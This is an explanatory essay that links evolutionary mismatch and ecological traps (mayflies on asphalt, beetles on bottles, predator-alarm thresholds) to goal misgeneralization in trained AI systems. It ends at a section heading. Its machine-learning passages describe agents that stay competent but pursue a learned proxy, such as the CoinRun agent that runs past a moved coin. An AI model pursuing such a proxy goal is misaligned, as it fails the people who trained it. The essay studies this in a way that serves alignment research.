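# What evolutionary mismatch studies predict about proxy goals out of distribution

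## Proxy goals, evolved drives and changed environments

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring than others do. It shapes bodies and also drives, such as hunger, sexual desire, fear, or a preference for certain nesting places. Few of these drives are aimed at reproduction itself. A hungry person wants food, and a bird looking for a territory responds to vegetation. In the conditions where the drives evolved, following them led to offspring often enough for the drives to spread. When conditions change, following them may no longer do so, which biologists call evolutionary mismatch. Machine learning researchers have found a similar pattern in systems trained by reward. A system can earn high reward throughout training and then, in a new environment, pursue something that had only accompanied the reward.

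Four terms apply to both evolution and machine learning. The *objective* is what selection or training scores, which is reproductive success in evolution and reward or loss (a measure of error) in machine learning. A *proxy goal* is what the organism or system actually pursues, and it correlated with the objective under past conditions. A *cue* is a perceivable feature the organism or system uses to recognize what it pursues or avoids. Conditions are *out of distribution* if they rarely or never occurred during selection or training. For a person eating ripe fruit, the objective is reproductive success, the proxy goal is energy-rich food and the cue is a sweet taste. A diet drink is out of distribution because it has the sweet taste without the energy.

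### How a proxy takes the objective's place

Selection favors proxies partly because animals have to choose before they can observe the outcome. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that the cues an animal uses to make a choice are usually at least one step removed from the reason selection favored that choice. They imagine an insect-eating bird that settles wherever the vegetation is fresh and green. Its breeding success depends on the supply of insects later in the season, which it cannot see when it arrives. Selection can act only on the bird's response to things it can perceive, such as green leaves.

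In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that actions which led to reward become more likely. The system doesn't have to aim at the reward itself, since any aim that produces the rewarded actions will do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect systems to pick up a proxy when it is easier to learn than the objective, either because it depends on simpler features or because it is "denser", meaning that it gives a signal more often. They draw a parallel with evolution: people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often score higher on the true reward when they train on a proxy. A proxy may therefore be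 the best such an agent can manage under its training conditions, rather than a defect of training.

Machine learning researchers call this problem *goal misgeneralization*. A trained system stays competent in new conditions but uses its skills to pursue something other than the intended goal. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game whose coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the end.

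In goal misgeneralization, unlike ordinary breakdown, the agent remains competent. If an agent falls into the first pit, it has lost its capability, and we can infer little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment: the agent is maximizing some reward function, or it is a device following a rule with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralization requires that reward be low and that the first explanation fit better on average, which they write as p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learning framework and add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

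More skill does not fix the problem and can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model has a systematic bias, improving the world model makes the system better at planning toward the wrong goal.

Researchers disagree about how closely natural selection resembles training. Any prediction carried from one field to the other depends on how close the resemblance is, though the definitions do not.

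### Two definitions of mismatch

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a mismatch has to be bad. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a negative consequence of placing a trait that evolved in one environment into another. The paper acknowledges that a trait can be neutral or even beneficial by luck in its new surroundings, but leaves such cases out.

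Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, objects to that exclusion. He defines a mismatch as a change in the environment that prevents an evolved trait from producing the effect for which selection favored it, or makes it less able to, whether or not the organism suffers. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats. On an island without cats, these mechanisms never do their job, so there is a mismatch even though the mice are better off. He makes a similar point about one of Lloyd and colleagues' examples, the sunburn of people who spend most of their time indoors. The burn is bad for them, but living indoors may still be good for them overall.

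Lloyd and colleagues' definition is also wider than Cofnas's in one respect, because it covers traits that were never adaptations. Birds on remote islands may have lost their fear of mammals because selection favored fearlessness, or because mutations accumulated that selection did not remove. In the second case, the fearlessness has no selected effect to lose, yet it still gets birds killed when mammals arrive. This difference hardly matters for drives, since a drive that selection never favored is not a proxy for anything. The exclusion of harmless cases matters a great deal, because anyone who wants to know which mismatches do harm needs a definition that includes the harmless ones too.

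### Recognition failure and link failure

Cofnas sorts mismatches into four types, two of which have little to do with drives. In one, a trait fails to develop, as when thalidomide in the womb stunts the limbs. In another, a trait develops normally but stops working, as when soot darkened the trees that had camouflaged pale moths. The other two, which he calls misrepresentation and misresponse, concern traits that respond to the surroundings, including drives.

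In a *recognition failure*, the wrong thing triggers the drive because the cue no longer marks its old target. Males of the Australian giant jewel beetle recognize females by their size, red-brown color and bumpy surface. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) describe how the males mobbed discarded brown beer bottles with small bumps around the base and ignored fertile females nearby. After the manufacturer removed the bumps, the males went back to females.

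In a *link failure*, the drive still reaches its old target, but reaching it no longer serves the objective. Red-necked grebes settle at commercial fish ponds because fish are plentiful there, as indeed they are. But the fish in a pond are all of one age and too large for the chicks to eat, so the adults find their food and lose their young. Cofnas has an example with a cat. In the wild, a cat stalks more often than it pounces and pounces more often than it kills, since prey can escape at every stage, and each step has an appetite of its own to match. Shut in a room with a supply of mice that cannot get away, the cat eats several, kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and at last only stalks. The mice are real and the hunting works. Past the first few, it has stopped leading to meals. (Misresponse is a broader class than link failure. Cofnas also puts under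 it the rarity of genuine fear in safe modern societies.)

The two failures call for different remedies. Changing the bottle solved the beetles' problem, and sharper eyesight could in principle have solved it too, but getting better at recognizing fish would not help the grebes.

The line between them can blur because it depends on how one describes the target. Artificial sweetener is a clear recognition failure if the target is energy. Refined sugar is harder to classify. Cofnas treats it as misrepresentation, as a cue stronger than any that natural food emits. But sugar does deliver energy, so if energy was the target, the drive has reached it, and the problem is what surplus energy now does to the body. In cases like this, it is better to state the target before classifying the failure.

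### What a study must show to prove a trap

An *evolutionary trap* is a mismatch in which a once reliable cue leads an animal to choose a worse option when a better one is available. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) introduced the term in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* to cover any decision an animal bases on cues, including when to breed and what to eat. An *ecological trap*, which researchers have studied for longer, is an evolutionary trap that involves choosing a habitat.

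Robertson and Hutto require evidence of three conditions to show that a habitat is a trap. First, animals must prefer one habitat to another, or like two equally. Second, a reasonable measure of fitness, such as survival or breeding success, must differ between the habitats. Third, fitness must be lower in the preferred habitat, or in one of the two equally liked habitats, than in another available habitat. Robertson and Hutto call the trap severe if animals prefer the worse habitat. If animals like both habitats equally, it is an equal-preference trap, which probably does less damage to a population because it does not draw animals away from good habitat.

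Preference is the difficult part to establish. Many field studies infer it from where animals are most crowded, but a poor habitat may be crowded because dominant animals drove weaker ones into it. Robertson and Hutto therefore accept only evidence of the choice itself or of its necessary consequences: which sites migrants fill first, where dominant animals settle, which animals return the next year, where numbers are steadier than elsewhere, or what animals choose in an experiment.

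Robertson and Hutto then examined 45 papers whose authors claimed to have found a trap or which others had cited as showing one. Eight contained a reasonable measure of preference, and five met all three conditions. They rated three of the five as strong evidence: mayflies at asphalt roads, dragonflies at oil slicks and indigo buntings at artificial forest edges. They rated the other two as weak because the studies had no replicate plots. The remaining 40 traps may still be real, since many of the studies had set out to measure something else.

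Later reviews had more studies to draw on. Hale and Swearer (2016), in *Ecological traps*, noted that most research had looked at behavior across a few neighboring patches of habitat. Such studies can show that individuals choose badly, but they provide little evidence about whether a whole population declines as a result. Robertson and Blumstein collected 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap, far more than the earlier five. Those 43 papers covered 100 affected species. The search included every paper that cited, or was cited by, three core papers on the subject, and the count included only species whose conservation status the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed, so 43 out of 594 is not the share of tests that found a trap.

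### The sampling problem

These counts don't measure how often drives fail when conditions change. Researchers look for traps where animals are in trouble, and they have no reason to write a paper about a drive that keeps working in a new environment. Robertson and Blumstein faced this problem in their own data, where about 53 percent of the trapped species were threatened, compared with 12 percent of birds and 20 percent of mammals in general. Traps may push species toward extinction or, as Robertson and Blumstein concede, scientists who study rare animals may simply come across traps in the course of that work.

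Publication also filters the evidence. In a neighboring field, *A systematic review and meta-analysis* of insects and other arthropods in cities found strong evidence of publication bias toward negative effects. Research on traps may well have the same bias.

Studies that measured both preference and fitness without knowing the result in advance partly correct for this. Swearer, Morris and colleagues, in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, started from 518 studies of how sea animals respond to human-made change, most of which had nothing to do with traps. Only 18 combined an experimental test of preference with a direct measure of survival or reproduction. Six of the 18 had results consistent with a trap, seven showed animals choosing well, and five found no clear difference in fitness between habitats. On land, Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed how birds fare among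 introduced plants and found evidence of traps in 39 percent of the articles that had assessed whether traps occurred. Traps were the minority result in both reviews. The samples are small, and the true rate across all changed environments is probably lower because these environments were already suspected of doing harm.

Some animals prefer a habitat and suffer no detectable harm from choosing it. European rollers, which breed in tree holes, also use nest boxes, where temperature and humidity vary more than in natural cavities. *Increased microclimatic variation in artificial nests does not create ecological traps* reports that the birds preferred the boxes and bred about as successfully in them. One of the 45 papers in Robertson and Hutto's review found that female goldeneye ducks preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, with no detectable harm. Urban ecologists call such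 places "safe habitats". *What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) defines a safe habitat as a city habitat that animals like at least as well as the alternatives and that does not reduce their fitness. If it does reduce their fitness, it is a trap.

Machine learning has a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues designed their test environments so that the reward and a likely proxy would diverge. That was the right way to show that goal misgeneralization exists, but it doesn't show how often it happens when nobody sets out to produce it. In either field, a collection of failures is also a poor guide to causes. If most failed drives respond to a single simple cue, that is weak evidence that relying on such a cue causes failure until someone checks how many successful drives do the same.

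### Harm to what?

So far, "harmful" has meant harmful to the objective. For an evolved drive, that means fewer surviving descendants, which may not be bad for the creature itself. A couple who use contraception can act on their sexual desire without having children, and may be happier for it. Conversely, diseases that strike late in life, after reproduction is over, cause a great deal of suffering but barely affect fitness. Lloyd and colleagues count such diseases as mismatches because their definition includes harm to welfare as well as to fitness.

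The designers of a trained system usually choose its reward with some intention. If they choose the reward badly, a system that maximizes it will disappoint them. Goal misgeneralization is a different fault, because it can occur even when the reward was exactly right. Evolution has no designer with intentions, so its objective is only a standard for measuring organisms, and falling short of it is a failure only by that standard.

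### The question in symbols

Let D stand for the old conditions and D′ for the new ones. A policy is a rule for acting on what one perceives. Write U(π, D) for the average score on the objective when policy π operates under D, and P(π, D) for its average score on the proxy. Suppose selection or training has produced the policy π that makes P(π, D) as large as possible. Because proxy and objective went together under D, U(π, D) was high as well. The question is what happens to U(π, D′), and the useful measure is the loss

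L = max U(σ, D′) − U(π, D′),

where the maximum runs over every policy σ that the organism or system could have followed instead.

Robertson and Hutto's bird shows why the comparison is with an alternative rather than with the past. Suppose, using invented numbers, that under D a pair raises three young in a green patch and one in a drab patch, so settling by greenness works well. If foresters then spray insecticide everywhere and every patch yields one, the pair raises two fewer young a year, but no other choice would do better, so L is zero and there is no trap. If they instead spray only the green patches, these yield one while the drab patches, with fewer competitors, now yield two. A pair that still settles by greenness raises one fewer than it could, so L is one and the preference is a trap.

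*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralization in nearly the same way. The agent acts as a maximizer of some other reward R′ in both the training and the test environments, but this coincides with maximizing the true reward R only in the training environments. In the notation above, P(π, D′) stays high while U(π, D′) falls. Both definitions are idealized, since animals and networks rarely maximize any measure perfectly. Observers also have to infer P from behavior, and several proxies may fit the same behavior. The coin agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and only further experiments favored the first reading.

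Several features could make L large or keep it near zero. One is whether the change breaks recognition or breaks the link between proxy and objective. Another is whether the response is open-ended, meaning that it keeps growing as a cue exceeds every value met during selection or training. Supernormal stimuli, which are artificial objects that attract an animal more strongly than anything natural, exploit responses of this kind. A third is corrective feedback, a signal from the consequences of pursuit that reduces or redirects it. A beetle that learned from a fruitless encounter with a bottle would have some corrective feedback, and the policy π would then include a rule for changing its own behavior. Training variety may also matter, both in how many different conditions occurred during selection or training and in whether proxy and objective ever diverged in any of them. Finally, there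 may be pressure on the proxy, when some agent, possibly the system itself, works to satisfy or trigger the proxy without serving the objective. Fishermen have done this to octopuses since at least the third century by sinking pots of the size in which an octopus likes to hide.

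## Water insects that lay eggs on asphalt

Robertson and Hutto found strong evidence for three traps, one of which is asphalt roads where mayflies lay their eggs. The mayflies emerge from a stream in early summer, mate in the air at dusk and fly down to lay their eggs, often on a dry road a few meters from the water. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those laid on the road die.

Mayflies lay eggs on asphalt roads because of how the surface polarizes light. Entomologists had earlier proposed that roads served as landmarks for swarming, which doesn't explain the egg-laying, or that wet roads shone like water, which doesn't explain the eggs laid on dry roads. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, laid large test sheets on a road beside a creek near Budapest and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimeter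 square in 30 seconds. At the busiest moment for one species, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on shiny white plastic or aluminum foil. In a later test with another species, 160 landed on the black plastic and none on matt black cloth, so blackness alone was not enough to attract them. The black plastic polarized light differently from the other surfaces.

### How polarized light marks water

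Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and direct sunlight vibrates in all such directions equally. A smooth, level surface reflects horizontal vibrations more strongly than vertical ones, so the reflected light is horizontally polarized. If H is the intensity of the horizontal part and V that of the vertical part, the degree of polarization is

d = (H − V) / (H + V).

When 80 percent of the reflected light vibrates horizontally and 20 percent vertically, d is 60 percent.

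Before people built roads and windows, water was by far the strongest source of horizontally polarized light on land, because soil and leaves are too rough to polarize light much. This polarization was a reliable sign of water, and every known insect that needs fresh water to survive or breed can see it. For many species, it may be the only cue they use to find water.

Natural water bodies have a d of about 30 to 80 percent. Some of the light that enters the water scatters off mud or floating particles and comes back out, which dilutes the polarized reflection and keeps d below 100 percent. Dark asphalt, black solar panels and dark glass absorb most of the light that enters them, so the light leaving their surfaces is almost entirely the polarized reflection, and d commonly reaches 95 to 100 percent. This is a recognition failure in the sense of the previous section, but an odd one, because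 the cue is stronger in the false target than in the real one.

### Flies caught beside five rivers

Most earlier experiments had compared one strongly polarizing surface with one weak one. That shows which surface insects prefer, but not how they respond to polarization above the natural range. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, therefore tested five levels of polarization. They painted trays white, black and three shades of grey, then filled them with salad oil, which trapped any insect that touched it. Light reflected from the white tray was 16 percent polarized, less than from natural water. The two lighter greys, at 28 and 51 percent, were typical of water. The dark grey and black trays, at 87 and 99 percent, were higher than anything in nature.

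The researchers worked on lawns beside five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State. At each site they set out rows of five trays 5, 10 and 50 meters from the bank. Each row sat on a black plastic sheet that drew insects to the area, and the researchers rearranged the trays every 20 minutes so that no shade of tray stayed in the best position. They visited each site three times in May and June 2012. Each visit lasted two hours and ended half an hour after sunset.

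The trays caught 6,720 flies from 12 families, seven of which had enough flies to analyze. In all seven, catches rose overall with the degree of polarization. With the families weighted equally, the trays with 51 percent polarization caught more than the paler ones, the 87 percent trays caught more than those, and the 99 percent trays caught the most. Catches of nonbiting midges, which made up 2,790 of the flies, rose most steeply, and the increase was faster at higher degrees of polarization. Catches of long-legged flies rose least steeply. Distance from the river altered the response in some families but not in others, such as sand flies.

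Biting midges and long-legged flies were the one exception, with catches falling between the 87 percent and the 99 percent trays. Robertson and colleagues trace the drop to the row at 10 meters, since catches in both families rose with polarization at 5 and 50 meters. The drop is weak evidence that the flies had begun to evolve an aversion to artificial surfaces, because such an aversion should appear at every distance and should evolve near towns, whereas these sites were thinly populated and heavily wooded. The researchers found no single mechanism that would account for all the differences between families.

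The experiment has two limitations. Grey trays stood in for water, so the comparison with a real river is indirect. The trays also differed in both brightness and polarization. Robertson and colleagues doubt that the flies were just avoiding pale trays, because some water insects are attracted to bright unpolarized light. A trap must also reduce fitness, and this one almost certainly does, because eggs laid on a dry surface dry out.

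### Why more than the natural maximum attracts more

A tray with 99 percent polarization is a supernormal stimulus, which an animal prefers even though none of its ancestors ever met it. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that such preferences can arise because selection often penalizes errors on only one side of the natural range. Damp soil and wet leaves polarize light weakly, and a female water insect that lays on them loses her eggs, so selection removes insects that respond to weak polarization. Ancestral insects met no surfaces with 99 percent polarization, so those that would have been strongly attracted to it left as many offspring as those that would have avoided it.

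Suppose insects inherit one of two rules for how attractive a surface is (the numbers here are invented). Under rule A, attraction is d minus 20, however high d goes. Rule B is the same until d reaches 80 percent, after which attraction falls by two points for every further point of d.

| Surface | d (%) | Attraction, rule A | Attraction, rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet leaves | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Stream | 60 | 40 | 40 |
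| Dark pool | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Asphalt | 99 | 79 | 22 |

Without roads, insects with rule A and insects with rule B make the same choices and have the same number of offspring, so selection cannot favor either rule. Once there is a road beside the stream, insects with rule A lay on the asphalt, while those with rule B still lay in the stream. If a clutch in the stream yields ten adults and a clutch on the road yields none, the loss L defined in the previous section is ten for rule A and zero for rule B.

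Staddon's argument explains why selection did not prevent rule A, but not why real insects have something like rule A rather than rule B, since an untested response could follow either rule. Part of the reason may be that stronger polarization indicated better water within the natural range. Lerner, Meltser and colleagues (2008) suggest in *Reflected polarization guides chironomid females to oviposition sites* that polarization can indicate how much food the water holds for a midge's larvae. In that case selection would have favored a response that rises up to 80 percent polarization, but something else has to explain why it keeps rising above that.

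Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, offer an explanation based on the sense organs. They describe a stimulus s as a list of how active it makes each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli, written s·t, is what you get by multiplying their activities cell by cell and adding up the products. If an animal has come to respond to a positive stimulus s⁺ and not to a negative one s⁻, whether by learning or by evolution, then its response to a new stimulus should rise with

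R(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻.

An imaginary insect has two receptors. The first responds to the general surroundings and stays at 0.5. The second responds more strongly as polarization increases, with values of 0.2 for soil, 0.6 for a stream and 1.0 for asphalt. The stream, (0.5, 0.6), is the positive stimulus and soil, (0.5, 0.2), is the negative one. R is then 0.08 for soil, 0.24 for the stream and 0.40 for asphalt. Asphalt has the highest R even though the insect has no history with it. A rule based only on similarity to the stream could not rank asphalt above the stream, because the stream matches itself exactly.

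In this model, the response keeps growing as stimuli change from the negative one to the positive one and beyond. The direction of that change depends on what the animal had to avoid. In one experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist discuss, some rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and others learned the reverse. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded level toward the rewarded one. An open-ended response can therefore favor less of a quality as well as more. Male grayling butterflies, for instance, chase dark dummy females more often than pale ones.

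For other cues, such as the wavelength of light, the response peaks at an intermediate value. Changing the wavelength makes some receptors more active and others less, while the total stays about the same. Pigeons that had learned to peck for food at a green light of 550 nanometers, with no unrewarded color for comparison, pecked most at 550. Pigeons that had also learned that a light of 570 nanometers brought no food pecked most at about 540. Psychologists call this *peak shift* because the strongest response moves past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one. Responding declines again beyond the new peak, so an animal with this kind of gradient can prefer something slightly unnatural without preferring the most extreme thing available.

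Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects to humans and found the same two patterns in learned and inherited responses. Responding often keeps rising as a cue's intensity increases beyond familiar values, but it peaks near the familiar values when the cue varies only in how a constant amount of stimulation is arranged. They found no difference in principle between peak shift in the laboratory and supernormal stimuli in the wild.

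The model fits some cases poorly. In choice tests, gulls preferred lighter dummy eggs to darker ones, as it predicts, but did not reliably prefer pure white. Animals' responses in any test also reflect many other experiences, inherited and learned, and receptor activity cannot increase without limit. "Open-ended" is therefore best taken as a claim about the range of values an animal is likely to meet, which for a water insect now extends to 100 percent polarization.

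### The beetle and the beer bottle

The Australian jewel beetles of the previous section look like a second case. Females are larger than males and cannot fly, according to National Geographic, so the males fly in search of mates. When the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) put out beer bottles, two had attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males in all mounted the bottles, and according to WGBH (2013) none left until the biologists pulled it off. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. The beer did not attract the males, since the bottles were long dry and the males did not gather at the opening.

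A bottle is far larger than any female, so the males' attraction to bottles is weak evidence of an open-ended response to size. Gwynne and Rentz saw only six beetles on two bottles, and they did not test a series of sizes the way Robertson and colleagues tested a series of greys. The males might accept anything above a minimum size without preferring the biggest.

The male beetles used at least three cues (size, color and texture), and the bottle happened to match them all. This suggests that animals can fall into traps even when they don't rely on a single cue. Using several cues ought to make such accidents rarer, though it did not prevent this one.

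### Would a second cue help?

Relying on a single cue causes a different kind of harm from responding more strongly as that cue increases. *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels* (Száz, Mihályi and colleagues, 2016) describes how water insects recognize water using two thresholds. The reflected light must have a degree of polarization above a minimum, set at 15 percent for horseflies and mayflies, and its direction of polarization must be within about 10 degrees of horizontal. The rule has no upper limit on the degree of polarization. An insect that used only this rule would mistake asphalt for water but would not prefer it to a stream. This would be an equal-preference trap, the milder kind. The trap would become severe, drawing insects away from good water, only if their response kept rising with the degree of polarization.

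If insects lay eggs on asphalt because they rely on one cue, insects that use additional cues should make this mistake less often. The yellow fever mosquito also uses smell when choosing where to lay, and chemical signals can mask its response to polarized light. This fits the prediction, but it is only one species, and its use of smell does not by itself show that it avoids laying on artificial surfaces in the field.

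In *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on an Australian nonbiting midge. They released 25 to 30 adults at a time into small cages with several dishes of water and counted the strings of eggs in each dish after 48 hours. The females responded to salinity and to eggs that other females had laid. They laid fewer eggs in very salty water, but those eggs were less likely to hatch, and fewer larvae survived and fewer adults emerged. The females therefore had a relevant second cue in salinity, but they avoided salty water too weakly. In another test they preferred water from wetlands polluted with metals, though this did not reduce the survival of eggs or larvae.

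Extra cues can strengthen a trap. Asphalt roads are long and narrow like streams, the sky above them is usually open, as mayflies need for mating, and their warmth keeps the insects active for longer. Kriska and colleagues think all three add to the attraction. At night, many water insects fly toward bright unpolarized light as well as polarized light, and a lit, shiny surface can attract more of them than either cue would alone. To avoid the trap, an animal seems to need not just more cues but one that differs between water and asphalt, and to give that cue enough weight to override the polarization.

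A few insects also depart from the open-ended pattern. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier tests on four mayfly species. Three responded more strongly as d increased, while the fourth strongly avoided intermediate values, which they think would keep it out of a severe trap. Together with the results for the two fly families at 10 meters, these tests suggest that a steadily rising response is common among water insects but not universal. However, most of the evidence comes from attraction to test surfaces, and nobody has yet compared the shape of each species' response with how many of its eggs end up on real roads.

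### Breaking the trap

If polarization attracts the insects, reducing it should attract fewer of them. Solar panels are a convenient test because some already have an anti-reflective coating. Száz and colleagues compared a shiny black surface with a matte one with this coating, first on a Hungarian horse farm and then on a road beside a mountain creek. Horseflies circled, touched and landed on the matte surface much less often. Nonbiting midges came to both in similar numbers, because the coating had not lowered the polarization enough to deter them. Under overcast skies, mayflies preferred the matte surface.

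A threshold easily explains the midges' behavior. The mayflies' behavior is harder to explain, since the coating modestly lowered the polarization and a response that simply rose with the degree of polarization would have favored the shiny surface. The researchers swapped the surfaces' positions every half hour but used only one of each kind, so some peculiarity of those two surfaces may have affected the results. Stronger coatings may avoid the problem. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (Fritz, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) reports that coatings copied from biological surfaces remove nearly all of the harmful polarization.

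A cheaper remedy is to paint white lines across the panel. Lines a few millimeters wide are enough. Horváth and colleagues (2010) found that a white grid reduced or removed the panel's attraction for water insects, and SolarQuotes' *Make Sure Your Solar Isn’t An Insect Magnet* reports a reduction of up to 26-fold. The lines cover some of the active surface, which reduces energy output by about 1 percent according to Száz and colleagues, or about 1.8 percent according to Enviweb.

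Covering a percent or two of the panel with lines reduces the attraction far more than it reduces the total amount of polarized light, since the black cells between the lines still polarize light as strongly as before. The insects must be responding to how the polarized light is arranged as well as to how strong it is, perhaps because open water rarely has a regular pattern of unpolarized lines. Plain asphalt and ungridded panels would also provide this second cue. According to Enviweb, the grid experiments measured attraction, not reproduction, and it remains unclear whether artificial polarizers have reduced any insect population.

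## Animals that must recognize predators and parasites

Predators and parasites are harder to recognize than water, since many of them hide and some evolve to look harmless, whereas the roads where mayflies lay eggs do not change in response to the mayflies. Animals also have to respond to predators and parasites on weak evidence. A mouse that runs whenever it hears a rustle in the grass may miss a meal because of the wind, but if it stays, it may be killed by a weasel.

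### Setting a threshold for alarm

Signal detection theory describes how an animal should act on a cue that could come from something dangerous or something safe. Running from something safe is a *false alarm*, and ignoring something dangerous is a *miss*. An animal that runs only from strong cues has few false alarms but many misses, and lowering its threshold for running leads to more false alarms and fewer misses.

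Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the simplest rule for placing the threshold. If running provides complete protection, an animal should run whenever

q > cost of running / cost of an attack,

where q is the probability that a predator made the noise. If an attack by a lion costs 10,000 calories and running costs 100, the animal should run whenever there is more than a 1 percent chance of a lion. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are unnecessary, and yet no other rule does better. Nesse regards panic attacks as false alarms of this kind.

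The probability q depends both on the cue and on how common predators are. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, use the standard formula for the best threshold x, which separates the two:

P(x | danger) / P(x | safety) = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

Here p is the probability that a predator is present before the animal perceives any cue, F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. The left side is how many times more likely a cue of strength x is when a predator is present than when none is. If predators are rare or false alarms do a lot of harm, the right side is large and the animal should wait for a stronger cue.

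Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, an animal has to get better at telling danger from safety, which usually requires sense organs that take more resources to grow and maintain. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, call the placement of the threshold *bias* and the ability to tell danger from safety *discrimination*.

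### When only the frequency of danger changes

Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, compares two ways of detecting predators. A jumpy animal raises the alarm in 10 percent of safe moments and misses 5 percent of predators. A calm one raises the alarm in 5 percent of safe moments and misses 10 percent of predators. A correct decision is worth 1, a false alarm 0.5 and a miss 0.1. If predators are present half the time, the jumpy animal's average score is

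0.5 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.953.

The table gives the other scores. Its last row applies Autzen's payoffs to an animal that never runs at all.

| Animal | Predators present 50% of the time | Predators present 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpy | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| Calm | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Never runs | 0.550 | 0.991 |

The jumpy animal does better than the calm one as long as predators are present more than about 36 percent of the time. If they become rarer than that, its jumpiness is a mismatch, even though predators look and sound the same and its senses work just as well. The share of its alarms that are real falls from about 90 percent when predators are present half the time to about 9 percent when they are present 1 percent of the time.

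Autzen was criticizing the philosopher Kim Sterelny's claim that selection can favor the more error-prone of two mechanisms if its errors are less harmful. The example shows that less harmful errors are not enough, because the jumpy animal makes them in both columns but still does worse in one.

The loss also depends on whether predators become rarer or more common. When they go from common to rare, jumpy animals score 0.041 less than animals that never run, which is the loss L from the first section if these three are the only options. If selection then replaces the jumpy animals with ones that never run, and predators return, the loss is about 0.40, ten times as large. It is larger because running needlessly does a little harm each time, while failing to run from a predator can be fatal.

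The same payoffs also determine how far the threshold should move when predators become more or less common. Suppose that cues average 0 in safe moments and 2 when a predator is present, both with a standard deviation of 1. If predators are present half the time, the best threshold is about 0.7, and the animal runs from 90 percent of predators. If they are present 1 percent of the time, the best threshold is about 3.0, and the animal ignores 84 percent of predators.

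These results depend on the harm from each kind of error staying fixed while the frequency changes, and it may not. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues found many biological situations in which more predators make prey less responsive to an ambiguous cue. One possible reason is that an animal surrounded by predators is likely to die sooner, so it gains less from surviving any one encounter.

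### Newcomers that only look dangerous

Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih built the threshold rule into a model of an animal's whole life. In each period the animal either hides, which uses one unit of energy, or forages, which adds one. It reproduces when it reaches ten units, which uses six, and dies at zero. Real predators are present 10 percent of the time. The best threshold depends on hunger, and a well-fed animal should hide in response to weaker cues than a hungry one should.

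Harmless newcomers, such as tourists, are then added to the model, while the animals keep their old thresholds. The newcomers never kill the animals, and the animals never starve, because they always forage when they are down to their last unit of reserves. They still die younger, because hiding from tourists leaves them hungry, and hungry animals forage in front of real predators. Reproduction can suffer more than survival, since animals that keep hiding seldom build up enough reserves to breed.

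With newcomers present 22.5 percent of the time, reproduction fell by about 75 percent. When Trimmer and colleagues let the animals adopt the best thresholds for the new conditions, along with the best level of reserves at which to breed, the loss was still more than 60 percent. Most of the harm came from poor discrimination, which changing the thresholds cannot correct. Even with half as many real predators, at some frequencies of newcomers the animals lived longer than before but left fewer offspring.

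Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, applied the same kind of model to newcomers that are dangerous. As biologists had expected, prey responded poorly to predators unlike the ones they knew. A past with more numerous or more varied predators could protect prey against some newcomers, but under some conditions it made them more vulnerable. Prey that had found it easy to tell danger from safety could also be more vulnerable than prey that had found it hard.

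Under the threshold formula, prey used to conspicuous predators could often fail to run from a less conspicuous new one. If costs and frequencies balance, the best threshold is halfway between the average safe cue, at 0, and the average predator cue. Prey whose predators averaged 2 will run when a cue reaches 1, and prey whose predators averaged 4 will run only when it reaches 2. If a new predator averages 1.5, the first group will run from it 69 percent of the time and the second group 31 percent.

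### Do prey fail to recognize unfamiliar predators?

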